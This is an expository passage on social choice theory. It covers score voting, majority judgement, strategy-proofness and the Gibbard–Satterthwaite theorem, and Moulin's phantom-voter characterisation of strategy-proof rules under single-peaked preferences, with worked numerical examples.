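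d'Aspremont and Gevers characterise leximin by adding two conditions to strong Pareto, anonymity and independence. People who are indifferent between all the alternatives must not affect the ranking, whatever their level of utility. This excludes rules that follow the median, because adding or removing utility from an indifferent person can change who is in the middle. There is also a mild equity condition, which excludes only leximax, the mirror image of leximin that starts with the best-off.

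### Comparing gains and losses

Summing utilities requires a common unit but not a common zero, because adding a constant to one voter's utilities raises every total by the same amount. A rule that follows the worst-off needs a common zero as well. If we add 10 to all of voter 3's utilities in the example, the lists become (10, 10, 13) for a and (8, 6, 20) for b. The lowest utility is now 10 under a and 6 under b, so the rule's result changes from b to a.

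d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that the sum of utilities is the only criterion that satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity and is invariant under affine changes with a common unit. The mathematician John Milnor had found a short argument for a similar theorem about decisions under uncertainty, and we can follow it with two lists that have the same total, (10, 10, 3) and (7, 6, 10).

1. By anonymity, we can put each list in increasing order, which gives (3, 10, 10) and (6, 7, 10).
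2. Each person's zero is arbitrary, so we can subtract the smaller of the two numbers in each position from both. This leaves (0, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 0).
3. Putting these in order gives (0, 0, 3) twice, so the original lists must be equally good.

The same steps work for any two lists with equal totals, although longer lists may need more rounds. If one list has a higher total, we can subtract the same amount from everybody until the totals are equal. The reduced list is as good as the other one, and the original is better than the reduced list by the Pareto condition.

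Without anonymity, voters can have different weights. Roberts notes that when the weighted sums are equal, information other than utilities may still determine the ranking.

If utilities have a common origin as well as a common unit, we can compare both levels and gains, but there are still limits on how a rule can treat inequality. Suppose society considers (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally good. Doubling every utility's distance from 10 is a permitted change of scale, which leaves (10, 10) unchanged and turns (8, 14) into (6, 18). So society must also consider (10, 10) and (6, 18) equally good. As Roberts says, a rule of this kind cannot become more averse to inequality as the inequality grows.

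In these results, separate cardinal scales still lead to dictatorship, even though they measure each person's preferences in more detail than a common ordinal scale does. Other rules become possible when one person can be compared with another, as Nebel (2024) also emphasises.

Whether comparisons of utility between people have an objective basis is still disputed. Arrow thought they had no meaning. *Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) argues that data on people's actual choices make it possible, at least in principle, to compare one person's differences in utility with another's.

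### When voters stretch their scores

Sen's framework suits an observer who has already decided how to compare people's utilities. In an election nobody has decided this, and the organisers have to accept the numbers voters write down. D'Aspremont and Gevers similarly distinguish ethical judgements from political decisions, in which individual preferences "must be accepted as they are".

If we treat the scores on the ballots as fixed, score voting meets versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to numerical ballots. It produces a ranking for every set of ballots, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. Removing candidate c leaves the totals for candidates a and b unchanged, but only if c's presence doesn't affect the scores voters give a and b.

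Many voters might instead give their favourite the top score and their least preferred candidate the bottom score, to maximise their ballot's influence. Suppose all three voters do this and keep the scores in between proportional to their utilities.

| | a, with c standing | b, with c standing | c | a, without c | b, without c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
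| Voter 3 | 2.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 22.2 | 23 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Candidate b wins when c stands, but a wins if c withdraws, even though nobody's opinion of a or b has changed. Candidate c was everybody's last choice and could not have won, but its presence gave voters 1 and 2 a reason to score b well above zero.

When voters stretch their scores to fill the allowed range, score voting becomes majority rule with two candidates and relative utilitarianism with more. The winner then does not depend on the origin or unit of any voter's utility scale, so Sen's result applies to the whole procedure, from utilities through ballots to a winner, and independence must fail.

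How often this problem occurs in real elections depends on how people fill in their ballots. A voter who gives 8 to any candidate who would govern well, whoever else is standing, causes no violation. Ballot instructions can encourage this way of scoring but can't enforce it.

### Why add the scores?

d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem about sums assumes that utilities can be any real numbers, while a score ballot has a top and a bottom. Axiomatic characterisations of score voting by Marcus Pivato (2014, *Formal utilitarianism and range voting*) and Antonin Macé (2018, *Voting with evaluations*) therefore start with ballots instead.

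Reinforcement is a condition on how a rule combines two separate electorates that vote on the same candidates. If both rank a above b, the combined electorate must do so too, and if one is indifferent, the other decides. Suppose a rule always returns a ranking and satisfies reinforcement, anonymity, neutrality and binary independence. Suppose also that enough copies of any electorate that prefers a to b can outweigh any fixed group of opponents.

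Under these conditions, a voter who scores a at s and b at t contributes a fixed amount w(s, t) in favour of a, and a is ahead of b if the contributions add up to more than zero. Suppose three voters score a, b and c as follows.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | s | t | r |
| Voter 2 | t | r | s |
| Voter 3 | r | s | t |

Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a leaves the same three ballots in different hands. If a were ahead of b, then b would have to be ahead of c and c ahead of a, which no ranking allows. So a and b tie, and

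w(s, t) + w(t, r) + w(r, s) = 0.

Swapping the names of a and b shows that w(r, s) = −w(s, r), so w(s, t) = w(s, r) − w(t, r). If we fix r and write v(s) for w(s, r), each voter contributes v(s) − v(t). The rule therefore gives every score a value and ranks the candidates by their total value.

This argument supports adding up the values v assigns to the scores, but v could be any function of the score. For instance, the step from 9 to 10 could be worth five times the step from 5 to 6. Ordinary score voting also requires every step to count equally, so that raising a candidate by one point on one ballot always cancels lowering the same candidate by one point on another. People who doubt that voters use a scale so evenly have a reason to look for a rule that isn't based on addition.

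### Majority judgement

In majority judgement, the rule that compares medians, voters normally grade every candidate in words instead of numbers, on a scale such as excellent, very good, good, fair and poor. A candidate's median grade is called the majority-grade. If the number of voters is even, it is the lower of the two middle grades.

If two candidates have the same majority-grade, we remove one copy of it from each candidate's list and compare the majority-grades of what is left, repeating if necessary. Suppose five judges give A the marks 7, 7, 9, 10 and 11 and give B the marks 6, 8, 9, 9 and 10. Both have a majority-grade of 9. When we remove a 9 from each list, the lower middle marks are 7 for A and 8 for B, so B wins.

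Balinski and Laraki (2006), in *A Theory of Measuring, Electing and Ranking*, argue that voters need a common language of grades. If they have one, order statistics such as the median give equivalent results whatever numbers we assign to the grades. If each voter's grades have a private meaning, only the order of that voter's grades is informative. Balinski and Laraki show that no continuous, anonymous and unanimous method of combining grades then compares candidates consistently, and they regard this as another form of Arrow's impossibility.

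Balinski and Laraki think people find it natural to judge in this way. At a wine competition near Bordeaux in 2006, 60 judges, mostly in juries of five, tasted 1,247 wines. On the official form, they awarded points for fourteen attributes, and the total determined the medal. Balinski and Laraki report strong evidence that judges decide on a medal first and then choose points that produce it. These judges preferred to choose one of five descriptions, from "excellent" to "mediocre". But wine judges have training and experience in common, so their success with a shared vocabulary is weak evidence that a whole electorate would have one.

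In *Majority Judgment*, Balinski and Laraki go further and claim that their method is not subject to Arrow's paradox. This is true if voters grade each candidate against a fixed standard. If they instead use "excellent" for the best candidate available and "poor" for the worst, one candidate's withdrawal can change the others' grades, just as it changed the scores in the table above. Voters may be less tempted to grade candidates against each other with verbal grades than with a scale from 0 to 10, since "excellent" has a meaning outside the election.

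### Two objections to majority judgement

In the no-show paradox, a voter harms a candidate by turning out to support them. Suppose three voters grade A poor, very good and excellent, and grade B good, good and very good. A wins with a majority-grade of very good against B's good. A fourth voter then grades A fair and B poor. A's two middle grades are now fair and very good, and the lower one counts, so A's majority-grade falls to fair while B's remains good. B now wins, even though the new voter prefers A.

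This also violates reinforcement, because the original three voters as a group and the new voter alone both put A ahead. It can't happen under score voting, where a voter who prefers A always adds more to A's total than to B's.

Balinski and Laraki insist that a grade is a judgement of merit and has nothing to do with utility, since a judge can dislike a wine and still grade it highly. On this view, the fourth voter has given evidence that A deserves less than very good, so it is reasonable for A's grade to fall. This is a convincing reply for a jury, but less so for an election, where most voters care who wins and would be dismayed to learn that their ballot had defeated the candidate they preferred.

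Majority judgement can also elect a candidate whom most voters like less than a rival.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Excellent | Very good |
| Voter 2 | Good | Fair |
| Voter 3 | Poor | Excellent |
| Majority-grade | Good | Very good |

Voters 1 and 2 prefer A, but B wins. Defenders of the method reply that the majority's choice is the mistake. Sorted from best to worst, A's grades are excellent, good and poor, while B's are excellent, very good and fair. Their top grades are equal, and B's other two are higher. An anonymous rule that rewards higher grades and ranks each candidate by their own grades alone would therefore elect B. Majority rule chooses A because it doesn't take into account how much voter 3 prefers B.

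The two methods agree when the electorate is polarised, meaning that no voter grades both A and B higher than another voter does. Suppose the number of voters is odd and nobody gives A and B the same grade. We can line up the voters so that A's grades never rise along the line and B's never fall. The middle voter's grades are then the medians for both candidates. Everybody who prefers A stands at the front of the line, so if they are a majority, the middle voter is one of them and A has the higher median.

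Majority judgement faces harder cases, in which neither candidate has better grades in every position. Suppose that 50 of 101 voters grade A excellent and B very good, another 50 grade A fair and B poor, and the last voter grades A fair and B good. A's majority-grade is fair and B's is good, so B wins, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A. If we code the grades from 4 for excellent down to 0 for poor, A's total is 251 and B's is 152, so score voting would elect A. The median ignores how far the other grades are from the middle, so the last voter's grades decide the result despite the other voters' preference for A.

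## Can a strategy-proof rule without lotteries use strength of preference?

Comparing score voting with majority judgement is easier if we assume that voters put honest numbers on their ballots. We don't need this assumption for a strategy-proof rule, because no voter can get a better result by lying. But a strategy-proof rule that never leaves the result to chance must ignore strength of preference if no voter is indifferent between any two alternatives.

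### A short proof

Suppose the ballots of all voters but one are fixed, and let u and u′ be two utility functions the remaining voter might have that rank the alternatives in the same order, without ties. Suppose the rule elects x if this voter reports u and a different alternative, y, if the voter reports u′. If the shared ranking puts y above x, a voter whose true utilities are u gains by reporting u′. If it puts x above y, a voter whose true utilities are u′ gains by reporting u. A strategy-proof rule must therefore elect the same alternative whether the voter reports u or u′.

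Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) give this argument in a footnote to *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*. The argument extends to any two profiles with the same rankings, because we can turn one into the other by changing one voter's utilities at a time. The winner stays the same at every step, so the rule is ordinal.

Score voting is not ordinal, so it can't be strategy-proof. In the three-voter election, voter 1 prefers a to b and can make a win by lowering b's score from 8 to 1. Majority judgement isn't strategy-proof either. If voter 1's honest grades are 5, 4 and 0, reporting 10, 8 and 0 changes the winner from b to a.

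The same problem arises with only two alternatives. If the homeowners' association adds up its members' reported values, the first member can get the renovation approved by reporting 91 instead of 10, because 91 plus the second member's 10 outweighs the third member's −100.

The proof relies on the outcome being certain, because a voter's ranking alone then determines which of two outcomes they prefer. Two voters with the same ranking can disagree about lotteries, or about whether a better alternative is worth an extra payment, so rules that use chance or money need separate treatment. The proof doesn't require every ranking to be possible, so it also applies when, for example, all voters have single-peaked preferences.

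### Indifferent voters

If a voter is indifferent between x and y, a change in the voter's reported strength of preference can change the winner from x to y without giving that voter a reason to lie. For example, a rule could always elect one of voter 1's favourites. If voter 1 likes a and b equally and prefers both to c, the rule elects a when voter 1's utility for c is below 5, and b otherwise. It breaks all other ties alphabetically. Nobody can gain by lying, because voter 1 always gets a favourite and the other voters have no influence. The winner changes from a to b when voter 1's utilities for (a, b, c) change from (10, 10, 0) to (10, 10, 8), so the rule is cardinal.

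This doesn't help a group that wants to maximise total utility. A voter's reported strengths of preference can change the outcome only between alternatives the voter likes equally, so they don't affect which of the two has the higher total.

Carroll (2018), in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, considers an organiser whose goal depends only on voters' rankings, which may include ties, and never calls for a lottery. If the organiser can achieve this goal by asking for utilities, whatever those utilities are, then asking for rankings is enough. The organiser can collect rankings, replace each with a fixed utility function that represents it, and apply the original rule. A voter who gained by reporting a false ranking under this procedure could also have gained by reporting false utilities under the original rule.

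Indifference can also remove the incentive to lie. Approval voting is strategy-proof when each voter divides the alternatives into two tiers and likes all those in the same tier equally, a result that *The Obnoxious Facility Location Game with Dichotomous Preferences* (2021) credits to Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn. An honest voter approves the whole top tier, so a false ballot can only take votes from the top tier or give votes to the bottom one. Neither change can turn a bottom-tier winner into a top-tier winner. The rule is ordinal for these voters because a ranking with ties determines which alternatives they approve.

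The same paper also proves that a weighted version, in which some voters' approvals count for more than others', is strategy-proof. Organisers could therefore give extra weight to people with a lot at stake, but the weights must be public knowledge, and voters cannot choose their own.

Approval voting is no longer strategy-proof when voters have finer preferences, as *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) notes. If our three voters approve everything they score at 5 or more, voter 1 can turn b's win into a tie with a by not approving b, which helps voter 1 if ties go to a.

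### Ordinal rules are not always strategy-proof

The Borda count ignores strength of preference, but voters can still manipulate it. In the earlier three-voter election, a wins if voter 3 truthfully reports b, a, c, but ties with b if voter 3 reports b, c, a. If ties go to b, voter 3 gains by lying.

If we add a fourth alternative, d, that everybody ranks last, the manipulation works even without a favourable tie-break. With honest ballots, a beats b by 8 points to 7. If voter 3 moves a from second place to last, a drops to 6 points and b wins with 7. Shah's lecture slides *CSC304 L15* use this example with a and b swapped. They also quote Borda's reply to his critics, that his scheme was "intended only for honest men".

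Some ordinal rules are strategy-proof, such as always electing voter 1's favourite, always electing a, or holding a majority vote between a and b. The first gives one person all the power, and the other two allow at most two alternatives to win.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose voters can submit any ranking and the rule always elects exactly one alternative. If at least three alternatives can win and the rule is strategy-proof, it must be a dictatorship, which always elects the same voter's favourite among the alternatives that can win. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently, in articles published in 1973 and 1975.

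The result confirmed a suspicion that Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson had expressed in 1961. According to Vlek's *Allan Gibbard* (2009), they wrote that a voting procedure immune to strategic voting seemed unlikely to exist, but they had proved a similar result only for a narrower class of procedures.

Gibbard's proof turns a strategy-proof rule into a social welfare function and applies Arrow's theorem. Vlek outlines a version that allows indifference. We can fill in the steps for strict rankings as follows, looking only at alternatives that can win.

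1. Suppose x wins, and one voter changes their ranking but keeps everything that was below x below it. Then x still wins. If w won instead, there are two cases. Either the voter originally preferred w to x and would have gained by submitting the new ranking, or w is below x in both rankings and a voter with the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.
2. If everybody ranks x first, x wins. We can start from any profile where x wins and raise it to the top of one ballot after another.
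3. To compare x and y, move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and put the other alternatives below in a fixed order. Either x or y must win. If z won, it would still win after we put x first on every ballot, by step 1, which contradicts step 2. Society ranks the winner above the other alternative.
4. This comparison satisfies the Pareto condition by step 2. It satisfies independence because the rearranged ballots depend only on how voters rank x against y.
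5. The comparisons cannot form a cycle. If we move x, y and z to the top of every ballot, one of them wins, say x. Moving z back down puts nothing new above x, so x beats y. In the same way, x beats z.

By Arrow's theorem, the resulting social welfare function has a dictator. Suppose the original rule elects x although the dictator prefers y. Moving x and y to the top of every ballot puts nothing new above x, so x still wins and the social ranking places x above y. But the dictator prefers y, so the social ranking must place y above x, which is a contradiction. The original rule must therefore elect the dictator's favourite.

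The theorem also applies to rules that collect utilities. By the short proof, any such rule that is strategy-proof must be ordinal when preferences are strict, so it uses only the rankings.

### Any form of ballot

With score ballots, it may also be unclear what an honest ballot is. Two people with the same preferences might both try to answer truthfully, and one might give a good candidate 8 and the other 6. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, avoids this problem by proving a more general theorem about what he calls game forms. A game form is any procedure without chance in which each person chooses an action and the actions together determine an outcome. An action could be a ranking, a list of scores or a plan for several rounds of voting.

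A ballot is dominant for a voter if, whatever the others do, it gives an outcome at least as good for that voter as any other ballot would. Gibbard proves that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes and gives every voter a dominant ballot whatever their preferences, then one person can force any of the outcomes. This is because an official could collect rankings and fill in each voter's dominant ballot. That would give a strategy-proof rule for rankings, which must be a dictatorship.

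A more detailed score ballot therefore can't solve the problem. The table shows what happens when voter 1, with utilities of 10, 8 and 0, faces two pairs of ballots from the other voters.

| Voter 1's ballot | Others submit (10, 6, 2) and (3, 10, 1) | Others submit (2, 3, 8) and (1, 3, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 8, 0) | b wins, 24 to 23 | c wins, 15 to 14 |
| (10, 0, 0) | a wins, 23 to 16 | c wins, 15 to 13 |
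| (10, 10, 0) | b wins, 26 to 23 | b wins, 16 to 15 |

Voting honestly is a mistake for voter 1 in both cases. In the first, voter 1 must give b at most 7 points to elect a. In the second, a cannot win, and voter 1 must give b at least 9 points to keep it from losing to c, so no single ballot gets the best available outcome in both cases.

The theorem proves only that some voter has such an opportunity in some situation, not how often these opportunities arise. Vlek points out that voters may miss the opportunity through ignorance or refuse it out of integrity.

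### Is it safe to support a favourite?

Supporters of score and approval voting defend these rules on the narrower ground that voters never need to abandon their favourite. This is true because raising a favourite to the top score either leaves the winner unchanged or makes the favourite win.

Plurality gives no such assurance. Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, discuss New York's 1970 US Senate election, which the conservative James Buckley won with 39 per cent of the vote. His more liberal rivals, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, received 37 and 24 per cent. A Goodell supporter who wanted to stop Buckley had a good reason to vote for Ottinger instead, but under approval voting could have voted for both. Brams and Fishburn cite an estimate that Goodell would have won under approval voting with about 59 per cent, against about 55 per cent for each of the others.

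Suppose a voter knows the other ballots and a fixed order breaks ties. Let x be the best alternative the voter can get elected. The voter can elect x by giving the top score to x and everything better, and the bottom score to the rest. Compared with any ballot that elects x, this one gives x at least as many points and gives no more to anything worse, so nothing worse can win. The voter therefore never needs to score a less preferred alternative above a more preferred one.

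This no longer holds if the voter is unsure how others will vote. Suppose a voter ranks four candidates a, b, c, d and expects a close race either between a and b or between c and d. Approving only a and c helps the preferred candidate in either race. Approving the favourite is still safe, but the ballot no longer matches the voter's ranking, because it approves c and not b.

In *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*, Endriss calls an approval ballot sincere if the voter prefers every approved candidate to every unapproved one. Most voters have several sincere ballots. In the table, voter 1 does best by approving only a in the first case and both a and b in the second. Both ballots are sincere, but choosing between them requires knowing how the others will vote. Endriss quotes the political scientist Richard Niemi, who complained in 1984 that this "almost begs voters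 to behave strategically".

One response is to ask for less than strategy-proofness. *Fully Sincere Voting* suggests that it may be enough for some honest ballot to be a best reply in every situation, even if that ballot changes with the situation. For example, approving only a could be honest when the alternative is b, and approving both a and b could be honest when the alternative is c. Brams and Fishburn also use a comparative standard, calling approval voting the "most strategyproof" of the systems that use one ballot and no ranking.

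These advantages over plurality don't show that score voting reliably measures strength of preference. Voter 1's utility for b is 8, but the two best ballots of the kind described above give b 0 or 10.

### What neutrality adds

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to rules under which only one or two alternatives can win, but neutrality excludes these rules when there are three or more alternatives. If a resolute and neutral rule elects x in some profile, it must elect y when the names x and y are swapped, so every alternative can win. For example, a majority vote between a and b is not neutral when there is a third alternative c. If the rule elects b in some profile, neutrality requires it to elect c when the names b and c are swapped, but it never elects c.

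A dictatorship is neutral, because renaming the alternatives renames the dictator's favourite in the same way. So if there are at least three alternatives and voters may have any strict preferences, the dictatorships are exactly the rules that are resolute, neutral and strategy-proof.

No such rule for two or more voters is also anonymous. With five voters and three alternatives, Moulin's conditions allow a rule that is anonymous, neutral, resolute and efficient, but the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that every rule with these properties can be manipulated by some voter. The theorem does not apply if preferences are single-peaked, and the median is then strategy-proof.

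With two alternatives, a group has more strategy-proof rules to choose from. A resolute rule is strategy-proof if an extra vote for an alternative never makes it lose, because voters can't help the alternative they prefer by voting for the other one. Majority rule with an odd number of voters and the rule for nine voters in three districts are both examples. But the homeowners can't use any of these rules to block the renovation when the third member would lose 100 and approve it when that member would lose only 5.

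## Which strategy-proof rules on a line commute with changes of scale?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may rank the alternatives in any order. If the alternatives are points on a line, some rankings are implausible, and excluding them allows many strategy-proof rules that treat voters equally. Of these rules, only the order statistics commute with every order-preserving change of scale. The others depend on fixed points on the scale.

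### Single-peaked preferences

A voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter has one favourite point, called the peak, and likes other points less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948. In *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) note that it would be surprising if a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20 per cent ranked 70 per cent second and 40 per cent third.

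The definition only restricts how a voter ranks points on the same side of the peak. A voter with a peak at 20 must prefer 30 to 40 and 10 to 5, but may rank 10 either above or below 30.

Preferences stay single-peaked under any order-preserving change of scale. If the neighbours from the earlier example vote on the area of their square park instead of its side length, a peak at 20 metres becomes a peak at 400 square metres, and the voter still likes sizes less the further they are from the peak on either side. Relative distances from the peak can change, however. A neighbour who likes 10 and 30 metres equally also likes 100 and 900 square metres equally, although 900 is much further from 400 than 100 is.

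### Exaggeration under the mean and the median

If the neighbours honestly report 10, 20 and 60 metres, the mean is 30. The third neighbour can raise the mean to 60 by reporting 150.

The median is 20 metres, and the third neighbour can't increase it. Any report above 20 leaves the median unchanged, and a report of 12 would lower it to 12. Similarly, the first neighbour, who wants a smaller park, can't reduce the median, and the second already gets the size they want. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) draws the same contrast for groups that estimate a quantity. Averaging can reward people for misreporting their judgements, while the median and other quantiles do not.

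*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) turns this reasoning into a general test for rules that take only voters' peaks as input. A voter whose peak is below the outcome must not be able to lower the outcome by reporting a different peak, and a voter whose peak is above it must not be able to raise it.

The test forbids a false report from lowering the outcome past a voter's peak, even though not every voter would gain from this. Suppose a voter's peak is 10, the outcome is 20 and a false report would lower it to 5. Some voters with this peak would rather keep 20, but others dislike high numbers more than low ones, so they would prefer 5 and gain by lying. A rule that uses only peaks cannot distinguish between these voters, so it must not let any of them lower the outcome this way.

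### Moulin's theorem

In 1980 Hervé Moulin described all the rules that pass this test and treat voters equally. A rule for n voters is anonymous and strategy-proof exactly when there are n + 1 fixed values α₀ ≤ α₁ ≤ … ≤ αₙ such that

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = the median of x₁, …, xₙ, α₀, …, αₙ.

Moulin called the fixed values phantom voters because they count like ballots that never change. They may lie at the ends of the scale, which are plus and minus infinity on the real line.

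To see why every such rule has this form, let αₖ be the outcome when k voters report the top of the scale and the others report the bottom. Suppose a profile's outcome y lies below k reports and above the other n − k. A voter who reports more than y can switch to the top of the scale without changing the outcome. By the test, the switch can't raise the outcome. It can't lower the outcome either, because a voter whose peak is at the top would then gain by switching back. Voters who report less than y can switch to the bottom in the same way. After all these switches the outcome is still y, so y = αₖ.

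It remains to check that y is the median. The n − k lower reports and the k phantoms α₀, …, αₖ₋₁ are n values at or below y. The k higher reports and the n − k phantoms αₖ₊₁, …, αₙ are n values at or above y. If y is one of the reports, moving that report to the bottom and then to the top shows that y lies between two neighbouring phantoms, and a similar count shows that y is the median.

Suppose the rule must also respect unanimity. If everybody reports the bottom of the scale, the outcome must be the bottom, so α₀ must be there too. For the same reason, αₙ must be at the top. These two phantoms cancel, leaving n − 1. Jennings and colleagues show that if every point can win in some profile, the rule respects unanimity and is also efficient.

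Many authors state the theorem with n − 1 phantoms. Narayanan (2021) does so in *Single-peaked domains with designer uncertainty* and counts the rules that remain. With m alternatives in a fixed order, the phantoms can be placed in C(m + n − 2, n − 1) ways, so three voters and five alternatives give 15 rules.

Moulin also described the strategy-proof rules that are not anonymous. Each group S of voters has a fixed value β_S, and

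f(x₁, …, xₙ) = the maximum, over all groups S, of the smaller of β_S and the lowest report in S.

This resembles the earlier formula for continuous covariant rules, except that β_S now limits how high each group can hold the outcome.

All these rules are ordinal because they use only the voters' peaks. Whether they commute with changes of scale depends on where the phantoms lie.

### Phantoms at the ends and phantoms inside the scale

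The k-th lowest report is the median of the reports together with n − k phantoms at the bottom of the scale and k − 1 at the top. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location*, a 2025 study of where to build a shared facility, uses this kind of rule and one with all its phantoms in the middle. The table shows some rules for three voters on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Phantoms | Rule | Commutes with order-preserving changes of scale? |
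|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Lowest report | yes |
| 0 and 1 | Median | yes |
| 1 and 1 | Highest report | yes |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2, unless all the reports lie on the same side of it; then the report nearest to 1/2 | no |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | Uniform median, described below | no |

*Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (2025) notes that placing the facility at the leftmost person's location is the same as putting n − 1 phantoms at 0.

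The simplest example of an interior phantom has two voters and one phantom at 0.5. If the voters report 0.2 and 0.8, the median of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.5. Squaring the scale, which is an increasing map of [0, 1] onto itself, changes the reports to 0.04 and 0.64, but the median of 0.04, 0.5 and 0.64 is still 0.5. Covariance would require 0.5² = 0.25, so the rule gives a different decision on the new scale, although it remains strategy-proof there.

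The rule fails to commute with squaring because we square the reports but not the phantom. If we also squared the phantom, the outcome would be the median of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, which is 0.25.

Any phantom strictly inside an interval causes the same failure. If k voters report the top of the scale and the rest report the bottom, the outcome is αₖ. An increasing map of the interval onto itself fixes both ends, so it doesn't change these reports or the outcome. But if αₖ is strictly inside the interval, some of these maps move it, so the rule doesn't commute with them.

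Jennings and colleagues prove a general version that doesn't assume anonymity. They call covariance "ordinality". For a strategy-proof rule that isn't constant, on a scale they call rich, the following conditions are equivalent:

- The rule is ordinally covariant.
- Whenever every voter reports one end of the scale or the other, the outcome is also at an end.
- Whenever every voter's report rises, the outcome rises.

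The rule with a phantom at 0.5 fails the last condition, because raising the reports from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.9 leaves the outcome at 0.5. The theorem must exclude constant rules because a rule that always returns 0 on the scale from 0 to 1 is both strategy-proof and covariant. The scale must be rich because, as we saw earlier, every rule on a finite list of grades is covariant.

The paper defines a scale as rich if there is a third point between any two. This condition is slightly too weak for the theorem. For example, the scale made up of the rational numbers from 0 up to but not including 1/2, and all the real numbers from 1/2 to 1, is rich, yet every increasing map of this scale onto itself leaves 1/2 where it is. A map that raised 1/2 would have to match the rational numbers below it one-to-one with a set containing a whole interval of real numbers, which is impossible. No map can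 lower 1/2 either, because its inverse would raise it. A phantom at 1/2 is therefore compatible with covariance on this scale. The theorem does hold on intervals, including the whole real line.

The anonymous strategy-proof rules that are covariant are the order statistics, which we reached earlier by assuming continuity. Strategy-proofness implies continuity, because changing one report never moves the outcome further than the report itself moves. Conversely, Moulin's second formula shows that every continuous covariant rule on the real line is strategy-proof, so the two requirements are equivalent for covariant rules there. Of the 46,656 covariant rules for three voters, 18 are strategy-proof, and three of these are anonymous.

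The mode, with ties broken downwards, is one of the covariant rules that voters can manipulate. If the peaks are 4, 9 and 10 and everyone reports honestly, all three reports tie and the outcome is 4. The voter with the peak at 10 can report 9 instead and raise the outcome to 9.

### When a fixed landmark is useful

A phantom inside the scale is a landmark that the designer has chosen, and it can represent the status quo. Suppose a committee sets a tax rate and puts all n − 1 phantoms at the current rate. The rate then changes only if every member wants to move it in the same direction, and it moves by the smallest change that any member wants. The committee can still vote in any units, as long as it converts the landmark along with the ballots.

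Other landmarks make sense only if the numbers have a fixed meaning. Suppose five people are dividing a budget between a library and a swimming pool, and each reports the share the library should get. Three report 0 and two report 1. The median gives everything to the pool, while a proportional rule would give the library 2/5, since two of the five want it to get all the money.

The mean is proportional, but voters can manipulate it by exaggerating. The uniform median, also called the linear median, is both proportional and strategy-proof. It spaces its n − 1 phantoms evenly, at 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. In the library example they are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the median of all nine values is 0.4. Jennings and colleagues prove that no other strategy-proof rule is proportional.

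Neither the uniform median nor any other proportional rule is covariant. If 40 per cent of voters report 1 and the rest report 0, a proportional rule returns 0.4. Squaring the scale leaves those reports unchanged, so the outcome stays at 0.4, but covariance would require it to become 0.16. It makes sense to give up covariance here, because 0.4 means 40 per cent of the money and the committee has no reason to relabel it as 0.16.

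We can also describe these rules by how much support it takes to raise the outcome. The uniform median returns the largest number y such that at least a share y of the voters report y or more. Under this rule, giving the library 10 per cent of the budget takes the support of a tenth of the voters, and giving it 90 per cent takes nine-tenths. A quantile requires the same share of support at every level, so it makes no difference how we number the levels. "Grading curve" is Jennings and colleagues' term for the function that gives the required share at each level.

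The uniform median is also a strategy-proof substitute for the mean, which minimises the sum of squared distances to the reports. If peaks are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the uniform median has the lowest expected value of this sum among anonymous strategy-proof rules under which every point can win. For other distributions, the best grading curve can be different.

### Translation and more than one dimension

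For strategy-proof rules, covariance under far fewer changes of scale is enough to exclude landmarks. Suppose two neighbours report 10 and 60 metres and a phantom at 20 makes the outcome 20. If both add 5 metres to their reports, the outcome is still 20, but commuting with this shift would require 25. An anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof rule on the real line that commutes with adding a constant must therefore have all its phantoms at infinity. This makes it an order statistic, so it also commutes with every other increasing change of scale.

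Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, extends this to groups choosing a point in a space of any finite dimension, such as a location on a map. Voters rank points by their straight-line distance from their own peak. A rule f is translation-equivariant if

f(x₁ + v, …, xₙ + v) = f(x₁, …, xₙ) + v

for every vector v, so that moving all the peaks by the same amount moves the outcome with them.

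One such rule is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of the east-west coordinates and the median of the north-south coordinates. It is strategy-proof because, when all other reports are fixed, a voter can move each coordinate of the outcome only within an interval, so the outcomes within reach form a rectangle. An honest report brings each coordinate as close as possible to the voter's peak, which gives the nearest point in the rectangle.

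Jia's theorem covers rules for at least three voters that are anonymous, unanimous, translation-equivariant and strategy-proof, and have bounded individual influence, meaning that a single voter cannot move the outcome arbitrarily far once the other reports are fixed. A rule has all five properties exactly when there are perpendicular axes, the same for every profile, along each of which the rule takes an order statistic. The position may differ from axis to axis, but it must be somewhere from second-lowest to second-highest, because one voter can move the lowest or highest report without limit.

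The proof removes two voters at a time. If we fix all but two of the reports, there is a unique point that either remaining voter can report to keep the other from changing the outcome. With five voters on a line and three reports fixed at 1, 4 and 9, that point is 4, because if a fourth voter also reports 4, the median is 4 whatever the fifth reports. The rule that maps the fixed voters' reports to this point is also strategy-proof, and in this example it is the median of their three reports. Jia shows that if this smaller rule takes the k-th lowest value along an axis, the original takes the (k + 1)-th.

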